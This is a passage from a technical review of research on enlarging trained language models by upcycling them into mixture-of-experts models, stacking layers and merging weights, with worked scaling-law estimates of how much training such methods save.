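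*OLMoE* also overstates the savings from upcycling in the older result. In its example, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens is upcycled and trained on another 0.4 trillion. A model trained from scratch needs 2.4 trillion to match it, so upcycling saves 2 trillion. Liew and colleagues give the same example. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues plot both models against training time after the upcycling. When the curves meet at 120 percent of the original training, both models have had that much training since then, so upcycling no longer saves anything.

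After these corrections the two crossings still differ nearly threefold. Muennighoff and colleagues point to the different model type and to routing. In the half of T5 that reads the input, the router picked tokens for each expert, whereas in their own model it always picked experts for each token. They also suspect that OLMo-1B was heavily overtrained. It had seen roughly 1,500 tokens per parameter, while the best result for the compute spent usually comes at about 20. Weights trained for that long in a dense model may be hard to shift to a different solution after upcycling.

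That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in isolation. The small T5 model had also stopped improving by the time the Google team upcycled it. In the team's image models, upcycling had about the same advantage over continued dense training however long the original had trained, although continued dense training is a different control.

Wei and colleagues, at the Chinese company Kunlun, did vary the original model's training. They trained a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and kept a copy from the 100-billion mark. They upcycled both copies to 8 experts and compared them with a model from scratch:

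- With 100 billion tokens for each MoE model, the one from scratch finished about level with the one built on the early copy.
- With 300 billion tokens each, the one from scratch beat every upcycled model.

Wei and colleagues concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, a developer should upcycle if the budget is far below what the original model cost and train from scratch if it is at least twice that much. The rule does not cover budgets in between, where the T5 and OLMo crossings lie. The one run that could have helped fill this gap gave the late copy 100 billion tokens, at about two-thirds of the cost of the model it was copied from. The copy did worse than the model trained from scratch, but Wei and colleagues blame its learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training), which they had set too low.

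*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites the Allen Institute's OLMo-1B result in explaining why its developers again trained from scratch. It presents this as a choice for a long training run and does not argue that upcycling fails in general. Its main reason is that a developer with a fixed budget who first trains a dense model uses up tokens that could have trained the MoE model directly. This reason does not apply to an outsider who downloads a dense model that is already trained.

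### Making the copies differ

Drop-Upcycling, which Nakamura and colleagues devised to make the copied experts diverge sooner, erases part of each one. A feed-forward block has three weight matrices, which are connected through a wide middle row of units. For each expert, the method

1. picks half of the middle units at random;
2. measures the mean and spread of the weights attached to those units in each matrix;
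3. replaces these weights with random numbers that have the same mean and spread, and keeps the rest.

The same units lose their weights in all three matrices, so the other half of the block stays intact. Each expert loses a different half. If *r* is the fraction erased and the router picks *k* experts, about (1 − *r*)^*k* of the original block remains in all *k* of them, or a quarter when half is erased and the router picks two experts.

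The team tested this on dense models it had trained on 1 trillion tokens, and trained each MoE model on another 500 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter dense model averaged 32.5 over 12 Japanese and English tests, compared with 34.5 for an MoE model trained from scratch, 37.4 for plain upcycling and 40.3 for Drop-Upcycling. Erasing all the expert weights and keeping the rest of the model still gave 38.9, more than plain upcycling. So in this experiment, much of the old model's value lay outside its feed-forward blocks.

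The comparison at the next size up is unusually close to the case of a withheld flagship, because the team also had a 13-billion-parameter dense model of the same family. The table treats the 3.7-billion-parameter model as the sibling and the 13-billion-parameter model as the flagship.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (10²² operations) | Average score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
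| Dense 3.7B | 1.0 trillion | 2.70 | 38.7 | 0% |
| Dense 3.7B, trained longer | 2.1 trillion | 5.58 | 41.1 | 41% |
| MoE from scratch | 0.5 trillion | 1.98 | 40.1 | 24% |
| MoE by Drop-Upcycling | 1.0 + 0.5 trillion | 2.70 + 1.98 | 44.4 | 98% |
| Dense 13B | 0.8 trillion | 7.43 | 44.5 | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues state that the upcycled model matched the 13B model with about a quarter of the training compute. That is correct for someone who already has the 3.7B dense model. The figure is 63 percent when it includes the compute used to train that dense model.

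The upcycled model recovered 98 percent of the gap overall, but the share varied widely between tests. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it recovered 134 percent. With 18 billion parameters in total, it has more room for facts than the 13B model. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it recovered 54 percent. The "flagship" was also easy to match because it was only three and a half times the sibling's size, was trained on fewer tokens than the sibling, and had none of the reinforcement learning that separates today's flagships from their base models.

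Nvidia's researchers had tried erasing half of the expert weights in a 2-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement. But their run lasted only about 110 billion tokens, and Nakamura and colleagues claim an advantage mainly over hundreds of billions. In that team's trials, erasing a tenth or a quarter looked promising early on, but erasing half gave better results later. Plain copies may therefore work as well for developers with small budgets. Developers with larger budgets have adopted partial erasure. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which presents a family of multilingual models, combines it with small experts and reports faster convergence.

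### Adding experts to a model that already has them

Many large models with public weights, including Scout, Maverick and the first Inkling, are already MoE models. In *Expert Upcycling*, Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon studied how to enlarge such a model. They trained one with 32 experts per MoE layer and 7 billion total parameters on 380 billion tokens. They then copied experts until each layer had 64 and the model had 13 billion parameters, making more copies of the experts whose weights most affected the loss. The router still picked two experts per token, so the amount of arithmetic per token stayed the same.

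This study has the most complete controls of any here. One control model kept its 32 experts and trained on the same extra text as the enlarged model. Another had 64 experts from the start and trained on the full number of tokens. The share in the table is calculated with the 32-expert control as the sibling and the 64-expert control as the flagship.

| Extra training and test | 32 experts throughout | 32 expanded to 64 | 64 from scratch | Share of the gap recovered |
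|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 billion tokens: average of 11 tests | 48.5 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 73% |
| 190 billion tokens: MMLU | 43.9 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 66% |
| 190 billion tokens: BBH | 19.4 | 28.0 | 33.8 | 60% |
| 380 billion tokens: average of 11 tests | 52.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 92% |
| 380 billion tokens: MMLU | 47.5 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 92% |
| 380 billion tokens: BBH | 33.4 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 90% |

After the shorter run, the expanded model already had a slightly lower loss than the model trained from scratch (1.305 against 1.308), but it still did worse on knowledge and reasoning, so similar loss did not mean similar capability here.

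The paper reports matching scores and a saving of about 32 percent of GPU time, but the two belong to different runs. The saving is

(share of training done before the expansion) × (1 − time per step of the small model ÷ time per step of the large one)

A step of the larger model took 1.9 times as long as a step of the smaller one, so the second factor, the fraction of time saved on each small-model step, is about 0.47. In the shorter run, two-thirds of the training steps came before the expansion, which gives a saving of 32 percent. In the longer run, where the scores nearly match, half of the steps came before it, which gives 24 percent. An outsider who gets the small model for free has to run only the steps after the expansion, which saves 67 percent in the shorter run and 50 percent in the longer one.

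Smaller experiments in the same paper show how the result depends on the training budget. With models of about 1 billion parameters, extra training equal to 10 percent of the original run closed 35 percent of the gap in loss. Raising the extra training to 25 percent closed 64 percent of the gap, 50 percent closed 84 percent, and 100 percent closed 98 percent. When the new experts started from random weights instead of copies of old experts, the expanded model did worse than one with no new experts. Partly erasing the copies, as in Drop-Upcycling, did not help either, perhaps because the 32 original experts already differed from one another.

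Adding many experts at once worked less well. The team built a small model that uses 1 expert in 32 by doubling a 16-expert model, and it reached a loss of 2.81, close to the 2.79 of a model trained from scratch. Starting from a dense model instead gave 3.05, worse than the 2.89 of the 16-expert model without any expansion. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore suggest repeated doubling, though they tested only one doubling. *EMO* (2026) also adds experts in stages, on the grounds that a single step is too abrupt when there are many. Going from Scout's 16 experts to Maverick's 128 would take three doublings, but doubling would not bring either model closer to Behemoth in active parameters.

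### Deeper and wider models

Copying layers does increase the active parameters, and it can appear to save a lot of training. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, trained a small model on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it into a 7-billion-parameter model, and continued training. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the same loss as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 300 billion. The comparison includes the compute used to train the small model, which was less than 1 percent of the total.

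They also compared ways of growing a model from 400 million parameters to 1.1 billion, with total compute held equal. Stacking copied layers sped up training by 49 percent relative to training from scratch, while adding randomly initialised layers slowed it by 26 percent. None of the four ways of making the model wider helped. Copying was about as fast as training from scratch, and the others were 14 to 18 percent slower. ServiceNow's trouble with widening was therefore probably not just bad luck, and it seriously limits anyone who wants to grow a sibling into a flagship.

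Du and colleagues show that increasing a model's depth fourfold can work, compared with the one-and-a-half-fold increase in SOLAR. But their small models had barely started training. The one they enlarged to 7 billion parameters had been trained on about six tokens per parameter, while released siblings are often trained on hundreds or thousands.

*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) gives one reason why copied layers may fit badly. The units in a layer have no fixed order, so units in the same position in adjacent layers may do different jobs. A plain copy can therefore pass its results to the wrong places, and averaging two layers can blend unrelated units. The paper proposes matching units by function before building the new layer from its neighbours.

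### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies differ in how long the original model, the enlarged model, and the model started from scratch were trained.

| Study | Original model's training | Training after enlargement | Training of the model from scratch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (7B) | 10 billion tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | Enlarged model well ahead |
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues | Until it stopped improving | Over 100% of original compute | Same as after enlargement | Level at about 120% |
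| Muennighoff and colleagues | 2 trillion | 610 billion | 610 billion | Level at about 500 billion |
| Nakamura and colleagues (1.5B, plain upcycling) | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 500 billion | Upcycled model ahead |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | 380 billion | 380 billion | 760 billion | Nearly level |

Dwivedi and colleagues derive a formula that helps to make sense of this, adapting an argument from a 2025 study by Bu of growing models from zero or one layer. It compares two models that train for the same total number of steps, one enlarged partway and the other full-size from the start. The enlarged model's average loss exceeds the other's by at most

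*f* × (*L*_small − *L*_large) + (*d*²_copied − *d*²_random) ÷ 2*S*

Here *f* is the share of training before the enlargement, weighted by learning rate, and the *L*'s are the lowest losses that the small and large designs can reach. The *d*'s measure how far the new parameters start from their best values, and *S* is the sum of the learning rates over the whole run.

The first term is the penalty for time spent training a lower-capacity model. Du and colleagues kept it tiny by training the small model only briefly. The second term is the head start, which is negative if copied weights start closer to their best values than random ones do. It is divided by *S*, so it shrinks as the run gets longer, eventually to almost nothing. The derivation assumes a much simpler optimisation problem than training a language model, so it predicts tendencies but not where two curves cross.

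The formula does not explain every result. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, plain upcycling still led on test scores after half as many tokens as the original model had seen, while OLMo-1B's lead had disappeared after a quarter as many. OLMo-1B had seen more than twice as many tokens per parameter as their original model, which fits the idea that overtrained models make worse starting points, but the data and training settings differed too. Liew and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results to model size and the amount of training the original model had already received, and they fit equations to describe this relationship.

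### What carries over to an outsider

For most outsiders, it hardly matters whether a model trained from scratch would eventually catch up with an enlarged one. Even if it caught up with an enlarged Scout after a quarter of Scout's 40 trillion training tokens, as with OLMo-1B, the outsider would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to get there, a hundred times as many as ServiceNow used to enlarge Mistral-Nemo. At budgets like ServiceNow's, it is clearly better to keep the old weights, and the choice is between enlarging the sibling and training it further at its current size. Nvidia's experiment is the closest match for that choice, since it began with a finished model and added an eighth as many tokens as the model had already been trained on. Upcycling scored one to two points higher on MMLU than continued training.

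Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of training, which is a drawback when enlarging a finished model. He et al. found that an upcycled 2-billion-parameter model trained at that low rate did well at first but then stopped improving, and its experts remained nearly identical. Raising the rate back to its original peak made the model worse at first but better by the end. They saw no sign that the model forgot what it had learned, but they were training it on text it had already seen.

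Outsiders also lack the optimizer state, the running record of recent adjustments that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter, but this seems to matter little. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that restoring it did not improve their language models, and for the two larger T5 sizes they started from Google's public releases. *Llama 3 Meets MoE* (2024) also starts from a public model, upcycling Meta's Llama 3 8B with less than 1 percent of the usual pretraining compute.

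The missing training data is a more serious problem. Nvidia, Amazon, the Allen Institute, and Nakamura and colleagues all continued training on the original text or very similar text. Dwivedi and colleagues warn that changing the data during expansion may cause new difficulties, such as a router that stops using some experts. *SPRI* (2026) tests upcycling on translation without large-scale pretraining data, and reports that earlier upcycling methods did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. An outsider can avoid the worst of these problems by using large open text collections, as ServiceNow did, but no controlled comparison has measured how much capability is lost by substituting them for the original data.

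## Scaling laws fitted to enlarged models

Each comparison between an enlarged model and one trained from scratch covers only one pair of models. Released siblings are usually larger than the models in those experiments and have had far more training, so applying the results to them requires a rule for how the outcome changes with size and training. Liew and colleagues looked for such a rule for upcycling and expressed it as a scaling law.

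### What a scaling law describes

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. In its simplest form it is

*L* = *A* × *D*^(−α) + *E*

where *L* is the loss after training on *D* tokens. *E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term shrinks as *D* grows, and the exponent α determines how quickly. For MoE models trained from scratch, Liew and colleagues found an α of 0.161, so each doubling of the training text removes about 11 percent of what is left of this term. A second term of the same kind, *B* × *N*^(−β), covers the number of parameters, *N*.

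Developers fit scaling laws to small, cheap runs and use them to predict what a large run would achieve. This works well if the pattern continues beyond the data, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The law for upcycled models

An upcycled model trains in two stages, on *D*₁ tokens as a dense sibling and on *D*₂ tokens after the enlargement. The law for its loss is

*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−α₁) × *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln *D*₁) + *E*

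- *A* × *D*₁^(−α₁) is the head start. The longer the sibling trained, the smaller this factor is, and the lower the loss from the beginning of the second stage.
- −α₂ describes how the new tokens reduce the loss.
- α₃ ln *D*₁ is the interaction term. It works against −α₂, so the same amount of new text helps less if the sibling has already trained for a long time.
- *E* is again the loss that training cannot remove.

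An enlarged model therefore starts out better but improves more slowly if the smaller sibling was trained for longer before the enlargement. Liew and colleagues suggest that experts copied from a heavily trained sibling are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to diverge and specialise.

They trained dense models of six sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and upcycled them. In the main design, each layer had eight experts and used two per token, so the largest upcycled model had 6.8 billion parameters in total. To find the form of the law, they tried five values of *D*₁ with five of *D*₂ on a 0.1-billion-parameter model. They tested how well each candidate formula predicted a run left out of the fit. For the main design, the typical error was 0.0031 with the interaction term and 0.0095 without it. Japanese text and program code gave similar patterns.

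A joint version of the law adds a term for the sibling's size, *N*₁. Liew and colleagues fitted it separately for dense models, MoE models trained from scratch and upcycled models, with *E* fixed at 0.165 for all three. The law uses plain counts for tokens and parameters, and the natural logarithm.

| Training | *A* | Exponents for tokens | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.83 | α = 0.088 | 12.3 | 0.116 |
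| MoE from scratch | 32.0 | α = 0.161 | 7.05 | 0.080 |
| Upcycled | 16.3 | α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.000798 | 8.53 | 0.112 |

### The break-even point

Komatsuzaki and colleagues had found that a model trained from scratch caught up with an upcycled one after 120 percent of the sibling's training, while Muennighoff and colleagues had found that it took 25 percent. Liew and colleagues looked for the amount of sibling training at which the figure would be exactly 100 percent. At this break-even point, a model trained from scratch does as well as an upcycled model that was trained on the same number of tokens before upcycling and that number again afterwards.

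For a sibling with 1 billion parameters, they put break-even at about 4 billion tokens. The constants in the table roughly reproduce this. For the model from scratch,

32.0 × (4 × 10⁹)^(−0.161) + 7.05 × (10⁹)^(−0.080) + 0.165 ≈ 2.419

and for the upcycled model, whose exponent for new tokens is −0.085 + 0.000798 × ln(4 × 10⁹) ≈ −0.067,

16.3 × (4 × 10⁹)^(−0.043) × (4 × 10⁹)^(−0.067) + 8.53 × (10⁹)^(−0.112) + 0.165 ≈ 2.423

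The two losses are nearly equal. With the constants rounded as in the table, the curves actually cross at about 3 billion tokens.

The break-even point falls as models grow. Liew and colleagues approximate it, in billions of tokens, as 4 × *n*^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln *n*), where *n* is the sibling's size in billions of parameters. That gives about 1.1 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter sibling and 0.4 billion for a 70-billion-parameter one. Developers train real siblings on thousands of times as much text, so all of them are far past the break-even point.

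Liew and colleagues find that a developer who must run both stages of training would use compute better by training the final model directly. An outsider, who gets the sibling already trained, instead needs to know how much new training it replaces. The outsider may still need a lot of new training, because Liew and colleagues find that the efficient amount rises steeply with the sibling's size, *N*₁. For siblings trained on 2 trillion tokens, it grows as *N*₁ to the power 1.8, so a sibling ten times as large would need about 63 times as many new tokens.

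### An 8-billion-parameter sibling

Suppose an outsider downloads a dense model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Upcycling it in the same way gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. The outsider then trains this model on 1 trillion tokens.

The exponent for the new tokens is now about −0.061, and the predicted loss is 1.653. A model of the same shape trained from scratch on 1 trillion tokens would reach 1.677. To find when it would match the upcycled model, one solves

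32.0 × *D*^(−0.161) + 7.05 × (8 × 10⁹)^(−0.080) + 0.165 = 1.653

which gives *D* ≈ 1.5 trillion. The 15 trillion tokens already spent on the sibling thus save about half a trillion, or roughly 3 percent of their number. For the outsider that is still a third off the cost of training. At a budget of 100 billion tokens, as in ServiceNow's first enlargement, the same calculation gives 230 billion tokens for the model from scratch, so the relative saving is larger.

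These numbers extrapolate far beyond the data. Liew and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on about 74 billion tokens, and the example uses eight times the parameters and 200 times the earlier training. Even within their experiments, the joint law's loss predictions for held-out runs were typically off by 0.015, not much less than the 0.024 difference between the two models here. The published constants are also rounded, and allowing for any unrounded values consistent with them gives a 90 percent range of about 1.0 to 2.3 trillion tokens for the matching budget.

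The long-run predictions of the two separately fitted laws also can't both be right. The upcycled model and the one trained from scratch have the same architecture, so with unlimited training one would expect them to approach the same loss, or the upcycled model to level off at a higher loss. The laws instead give a floor of 0.83 for the upcycled model and 1.30 for the one trained from scratch. They may still describe short runs well.

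The size of the interaction term is uncertain too. When Liew and colleagues fitted only the 0.1-billion-parameter models, they got an α₃ of 0.008 to 0.01, about ten times the value in the joint fit. With those constants, the exponent for a sibling trained on 15 trillion tokens would be zero or positive, so further training would never reduce its loss.

### A check against a larger model

For an outsider, the more important comparison is between the upcycled model and the sibling itself, which the law for dense models makes possible. That law predicts a loss of 1.650 for the 8-billion-parameter sibling before any enlargement. After another trillion tokens of training, the upcycled model would have a loss of 1.653, slightly worse than the sibling's. If the flagship were a model of the same enlarged shape trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, its loss would be 1.544, and upcycling would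 have recovered about minus 3 percent of the gap in loss between the sibling and the flagship.

That would make upcycling pointless, but Nvidia's experiment with Nemotron-4 15B suggests the prediction is wrong. For that experiment's size and token counts, the law predicts a difference of at most 0.003 between the dense model and the upcycled one with two active experts. Nvidia measured a difference of 0.07 in favour of the upcycled model. The two teams used different text, so only the differences are comparable, but rounding in the constants can't explain a difference of 0.07.

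At this scale, the law seems to underestimate the benefit of upcycling relative to training the dense model for longer. Its estimate of half a trillion tokens saved could be too low for the same reason. But the curve for training from scratch could also be wrong, and Nvidia did not train a model from scratch to test it.

### The same slowdown in other methods

Two of the researchers later tested whether the slowdown is specific to upcycling. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025), first released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, reports over 450 runs. They made models deeper by stacking copies, made them wider, or kept them the same size and continued pretraining on code or mathematics. The same formula fitted best in all eight set-ups. The interaction term mattered most for stacking, where leaving it out nearly tripled the prediction error, compared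 with an increase of only a third for continued pretraining on code.

The slowdown occurs even if an outsider leaves the sibling at its original size, at least when the new text comes from a different domain, but enlarging the sibling seems to make the slowdown worse.

The law also implies that siblings with less training should eventually overtake heavily trained ones, which start ahead but improve more slowly. If so, an outsider with a large enough budget would do better with an older or less polished model. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover by stacking a 0.5-billion-parameter model into one with 1 billion parameters and training it for unusually long.

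| New tokens after stacking | Loss, sibling trained on 9 billion tokens | Loss, sibling trained on 74 billion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The gap halves, as the law predicts, but the sibling with more training stays ahead. In a smaller experiment, Liew and Kato stacked a 15-million-parameter model and trained it on nearly 2,000 tokens per original parameter. The order of the models changed from one measurement to the next, and by the end the differences were smaller than the random variation between repeated runs. They say they found no clear evidence for the crossover. Until someone finds such evidence, an outsider has no reason to prefer the less trained of two otherwise equal siblings.

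The law must also fail at some point, because its interaction term grows without limit and would eventually make the law predict decline instead of improvement. Liew and Kato propose capping the effective value of *D*₁, but their data do not extend far enough to determine the cap.

The stacked models did fall behind models trained from scratch. Liew and Kato's fitted law for ordinary training gives a 1-billion-parameter model a loss of about 2.15 after 148 billion tokens, already lower than either stacked model in the table's first row. Yet the paper's appendix puts the break-even point for stacking at 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model. That figure is not a sound basis for planning, because the same approximate formula gives about 100 trillion tokens for the 0.5-billion-parameter sibling, hundreds of times more than its own runs suggest.

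### Why heavily trained models may improve more slowly

Liew and Kato looked for a cause by examining the gradient, the set of adjustments that would reduce the loss fastest. In the second stage, models with more prior training generally had larger gradients. (A sentence in the appendix states the reverse for stacking, but the figure caption beside it agrees with the main text.) They interpret this as a sign that these models are in a steep region, where a small change in the weights changes the loss a lot and a better solution is hard to reach.

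The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The overall size of the weights and the unsteadiness of the training curves showed no clear trend, and a direct measure of steepness showed at most a rough trend. Liew and Kato note that their models already used gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits large adjustments, so an outsider can't count on it to remove the problem.

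They also offer a toy model, in which a language model learns features arranged in a tree. Every feature branches into *k* rarer ones, and the chance of meeting a feature in the training text falls exponentially with its depth. Because the number of features grows exponentially with depth, learning follows a power law with the exponent α = λ ÷ ln *k*, where λ measures how fast features become rarer. Liew and Kato then suppose that the first stage of training makes the tree bushier, so that *k* becomes *k* × *D*₁^δ. The exponent changes to

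λ ÷ (ln *k* + δ ln *D*₁) ≈ α − θ ln *D*₁

where θ is a constant. This is the logarithmic slowdown that they observed. However, they chose the rule for how the tree grows and did not derive it from anything known about language models. The toy model shows one way the pattern could arise, with no evidence that it does arise that way.

### How much a longer-trained sibling helps

In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of earlier training by test scores instead of loss. They took checkpoints from the training of a 3-billion-parameter MoE model, doubled the number of layers in each, and trained every enlarged model further with the same amount of compute. The table shows average accuracy on several standard tests.

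| Training steps before enlargement | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from scratch) | 30.6 | 38.8 | 8.2 |
| 8,000 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 6.4 |
| 40,000 | 41.1 | 47.0 | 5.9 |
| 88,000 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 2.6 |

The table fits Liew and Kato's law rather well, since the checkpoints that had trained longer started higher and gained less. This is consistent with the point Wang and colleagues stress, that more prior training leads to a better final model. Part of the decline in the last row may come from the learning rate, which was the same for every checkpoint and may not have suited the late ones.

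For an outsider, the third column matters more than the fourth. The most thoroughly trained checkpoints gave the best results in that third column, even though they improved least.

In a much larger experiment, the team trained a 17-billion-parameter MoE model on about 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers, trained it on 300 billion more, then doubled its experts and trained it on a final 100 billion. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2 percent on the tests, 6.2 points above a model trained from scratch with the same extra compute. (This is the 10.6 percent relative improvement in the abstract.) The enlarged model scored 5.6 points higher than the 17-billion-parameter model it came from, but only 3.0 points higher than that model would have scored with the same total compute. Nearly half of the 5.6-point gain therefore came from more training, and the rest from enlargement.

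### Whether better starting weights help

The interaction term might partly reflect how researchers copy the old weights. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer right after the last one. Wang and colleagues found that in heavily trained models, average weight size usually rises from the early layers to the late ones, so stacking creates an abrupt drop in the middle. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the drop was about ten times the usual change between neighbouring layers. Placing each copy next to its original avoids the drop. This gave lower loss and higher scores when the original model had trained on more than about 20 tokens per active parameter. With less training, the two methods did about equally well.

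Liew and Kato used stacking, so some of the slowdown they measured may come from the damage at the join, which gets worse the longer the original model trains. This damage cannot explain all of the slowdown, because they also found it in models that kept their size. Nobody has fitted the law to models with each copy placed beside its original. Doing so would show how much of the interaction remains.

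There is similar evidence for upcycling. Nakamura and colleagues found that with Drop-Upcycling, which erases part of each copied expert, the loss fell about as steeply as in training from scratch while the head start remained. Liew and colleagues saw no benefit from adding noise or changing some of the weights, but their experiments were preliminary, and the advantage of partial erasure appears mainly in long runs.

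*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make dense models wider. Its method multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds random noise everywhere. The enlarged model is worse than the original at first but recovers within a few steps. This method did better than Net2Net, an older one that copies units so that the enlarged model initially gives the same answers as the small one. The reason may be that shrinking the old weights leaves more room for the new ones to learn. The result partly conflicts with Du and colleagues, who found that none of their ways of widening a model beat training from scratch.

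Mallik and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to enlarged models and models trained from scratch, with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They treated the original model's training history as unknown, as an outsider often must. When doubling a model's size, their method beat training from scratch over a much wider range of training budgets than Net2Net did, but it lost when the new training was long enough. They recommend enlargement mainly for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter sibling widened to 16 billion, that would be 320 billion tokens. This is about three times what ServiceNow used for its first enlarged model, so a typical outsider's budget would fall within the favourable range.

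The size of the increase is a tighter constraint. The advantage shrank as the enlarged model grew relative to the original, and it disappeared beyond a certain ratio. Doubling was the most reliable choice. Going from Maverick's active parameter count to Behemoth's would take slightly more than four doublings, but Mallik and colleagues leave growth in several steps to future work.

### From loss to test scores

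In the example of the 8-billion-parameter sibling, the upcycled model's loss is 0.024 lower than that of a model trained from scratch with the same new training, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 19.2 percent instead of 18.7. No one could infer from this difference whether the upcycled model solves more programming problems.

Wang and colleagues found that adding a little noise to copied experts in an MoE model barely changed the loss but raised average accuracy by about 1 percent, so a scaling law fitted to loss would not reflect the benefit.

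Liew and colleagues checked test scores only once. Their 1-billion-parameter dense model averaged 50.0 percent on seven tests of reading, common sense and basic science, and the version they upcycled and trained on another 37 billion tokens averaged 52.9. They give no scores for the dense model with the same extra training, so part of the 2.9-point gain may come from that training rather than the added experts.

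## Experiments on merging released models

Enlarging a sibling takes a lot of further pretraining before the added parameters are useful. Model merging is meant to avoid most of this training by combining the weights of two or more trained models, with little or no training afterwards. Hobbyists have published many merged models, and large developers use the technique too. An outsider needs to know whether a merged model can do anything that the models it combines could not.

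### Adding and averaging weights

The simplest merge is an average. If *N* models have weights θ₁ to θ_N, the merged model has

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) ÷ *N*

*Model soups* (2022) averaged the weights of several versions of one model, each fine-tuned with different settings. Researchers usually keep only the best version. The averaged model often performed better than that one, and it takes no more compute to run.

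Other methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, set out the common ones. Task arithmetic subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version. The difference, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base, is a task vector, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_base + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

where λ controls how strongly the changes apply. Subtracting a task vector instead of adding it pushes the model away from whatever the fine-tuning taught.

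Task vectors can interfere with one another, for instance when one raises a weight that another lowers. TIES deals with this in three steps:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

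DARE drops each change at random with probability *p* and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, so that the expected change stays the same. If *p* is 0.5, a change of 0.40 becomes either 0 or 0.80. The developer then merges the resulting vectors by task arithmetic or TIES.

This example has three weights and two specialists. TIES drops the smallest change from each task vector, and λ is 1 for both task arithmetic and TIES.

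| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Code specialist | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Task arithmetic | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| TIES | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

Averaging shrinks both specialists' changes, and task arithmetic with a λ of one half would give the same numbers. TIES keeps each specialist's large changes at full size, but on the second weight it discards the code specialist's change.

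Someone still has to choose the method, the λ and the models. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses an evolutionary algorithm to make these choices. The algorithm tests many recipes, keeps the better ones and varies them. It can also search over which layers to use and in what order. Sakana AI complained that nearly everyone who stacked layers used much the same recipe, with little trial and error.

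### Why siblings of different sizes don't average

All these formulas work weight by weight, so every weight in one model needs a counterpart in the other. An 8-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and smaller weight matrices than a 70-billion-parameter one, so most of the larger model's weights have no counterpart. Scout and Maverick don't match either, because they have different numbers of experts.

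Even two models of the same shape may not merge. Yadav and colleagues review experiments in which networks could be averaged without harm if they shared part of their training, but averaging could ruin them if they were trained entirely separately. One reason is that units in the same position may have different functions in each network, as with copied layers. Some researchers reorder the units before merging, but most merges avoid the problem by combining versions of a single base model.

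An outsider can therefore merge a sibling with models fine-tuned from it. The merged model is the same size as the sibling, and its capacity is no closer to the flagship's.

### How much a merge keeps of its parts

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on eight kinds of task, such as summarization and multiple-choice questions, then merged two, four, six or eight of the copies. They scored each merged model relative to the copy fine-tuned for each task, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

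Merging worked much better when the specialists were made from a base model already tuned to follow instructions. With 8-billion-parameter specialists made from plain PaLM-2, the merged model's score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. With specialists made from the instruction-tuned version, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models lost less, and at 64 billion parameters the choice among averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE made little difference. But merged models still often did worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks.

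The merged models did better on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on. At 24 billion parameters and above, merges of more than six instruction-tuned specialists beat a single model trained on all eight original kinds of task together. This is the best evidence in the study that merging adds something. However, the unfamiliar tasks were short language exercises, such as completing a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to, so the result is weak evidence of how merged models would do on the difficult, lengthy work that distinguishes a flagship.

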